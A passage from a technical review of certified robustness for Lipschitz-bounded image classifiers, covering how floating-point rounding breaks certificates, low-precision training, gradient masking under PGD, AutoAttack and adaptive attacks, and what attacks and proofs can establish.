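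Raising L can't fix this, because a network that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be almost identical and still fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, so that their outputs differ by a fixed amount. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and bounds the rounding separately. Let $\hat g_j(x)$ be the gap between the top class and class j in the computed scores, and let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of that gap in exact arithmetic. The new check is

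$$\hat g_j(x)>L_j\,\varepsilon+E_x+E_\varepsilon,$$

where $E_x$ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it at every input within ε. Both terms are necessary because the proof moves from the computed score gap at x to the exact one, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then returns to a computed gap at the perturbed input.

The new certifier rejected all the known false certificates. On MNIST it lowered the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. CIFAR-10 inputs have large norms compared with the radius, so the worst-case rounding error is large relative to the Lipschitz term. Measuring part of the actual error against a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and added a bound on its rounding error, which cut the time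 to compute norms for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof checker has verified the theory, but not the Python code that implements it.

### Low-precision training and sampled constants

The largest Lipschitz networks use even coarser arithmetic during training. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits, and their optimiser restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, as well as on the certifier. As in Parseval networks, small departures from orthogonality multiply across layers, so a certificate based on an assumed constant of 1 could overstate the radius. An auditor can check for this by running Gram iteration on the final stored weights.

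That check doesn't cover rounding while the network runs. Murray's bounds become useless when a layer's width times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. For bfloat16 that error is 1/256, so the product for a layer of width 1,024 is 4. In float32 the product for the same layer is 0.00006. Running the finished network in float32 is therefore much safer, even if training used bfloat16.

Constants inferred from samples, such as CLEVER's estimates, have a more basic problem, because the samples can miss the steepest region. If the network is steep in only 0.01% of the ball around an input, a thousand random samples will all miss that region about 90% of the time.

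### When an attack makes a network look too robust

Accuracy under attack can be too high because the attack was weak. For example, multiplying all the scores by a large number changes no prediction but can disable PGD. If the margin at an image grows from 2 to 200, the cross-entropy gradient contains factors of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which float32 rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image appears robust. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradient and may let PGD find an adversarial example it had missed.

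AutoAttack guards against this and several other common failures. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a badly chosen step size is less likely to spoil the test. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It needs only the scores, so it can succeed when the gradients are useless.

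Liu and colleagues' penalty on feature relationships, for example, looked more useful under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the score of the network trained with the penalty by 3.4 points and the score of the network trained without it by 2.2 points.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so an adaptive attack is designed around how the defence works. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. Small changes to the image then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attacker leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient, but includes it when checking whether the prediction has changed. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Garg and colleagues' test of spectral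 features was not adaptive, because it used images altered to fool a different classifier.

Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly propose empirical defences that resist known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. A high score under AutoAttack is therefore better evidence of robustness than one under PGD alone, but it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

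### What attacks and proofs can settle

An adversarial example refutes a certificate if it lies within the stated radius and the deployed network labels it differently from the original input. When the radius is tiny, rounding can also affect the distance calculation, so Murray rechecked every pair of inputs in exact arithmetic. A single refuted certificate shows that the certifier is unsound for that network, but not how many other certificates are false. The 24 certificates refuted for the altered MNIST network are a lower bound on the number of false ones, because the search could have missed others.

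A failed attack does not prove that a certificate is correct. Murray's image search found no false certificates for the unaltered networks at their standard radii, but it could have missed some.

A formal proof covers every input, but only under its assumptions. Tobler and colleagues' proof assumes that the network computes without rounding, along with a few standard facts about matrices. Murray's examples don't contradict their theorem, because the networks that misclassified the inputs rounded their calculations.

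Running a certifier and an attack on the same network shows how much about its robustness remains unknown. For the unaltered CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141, the certificate that ignores rounding covers 46.1% of test images, and attacks change the prediction on at least 33.4%. The other 20.5% have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. Murray takes this as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose for this network, although a stronger attack might also change the prediction on some of those images.
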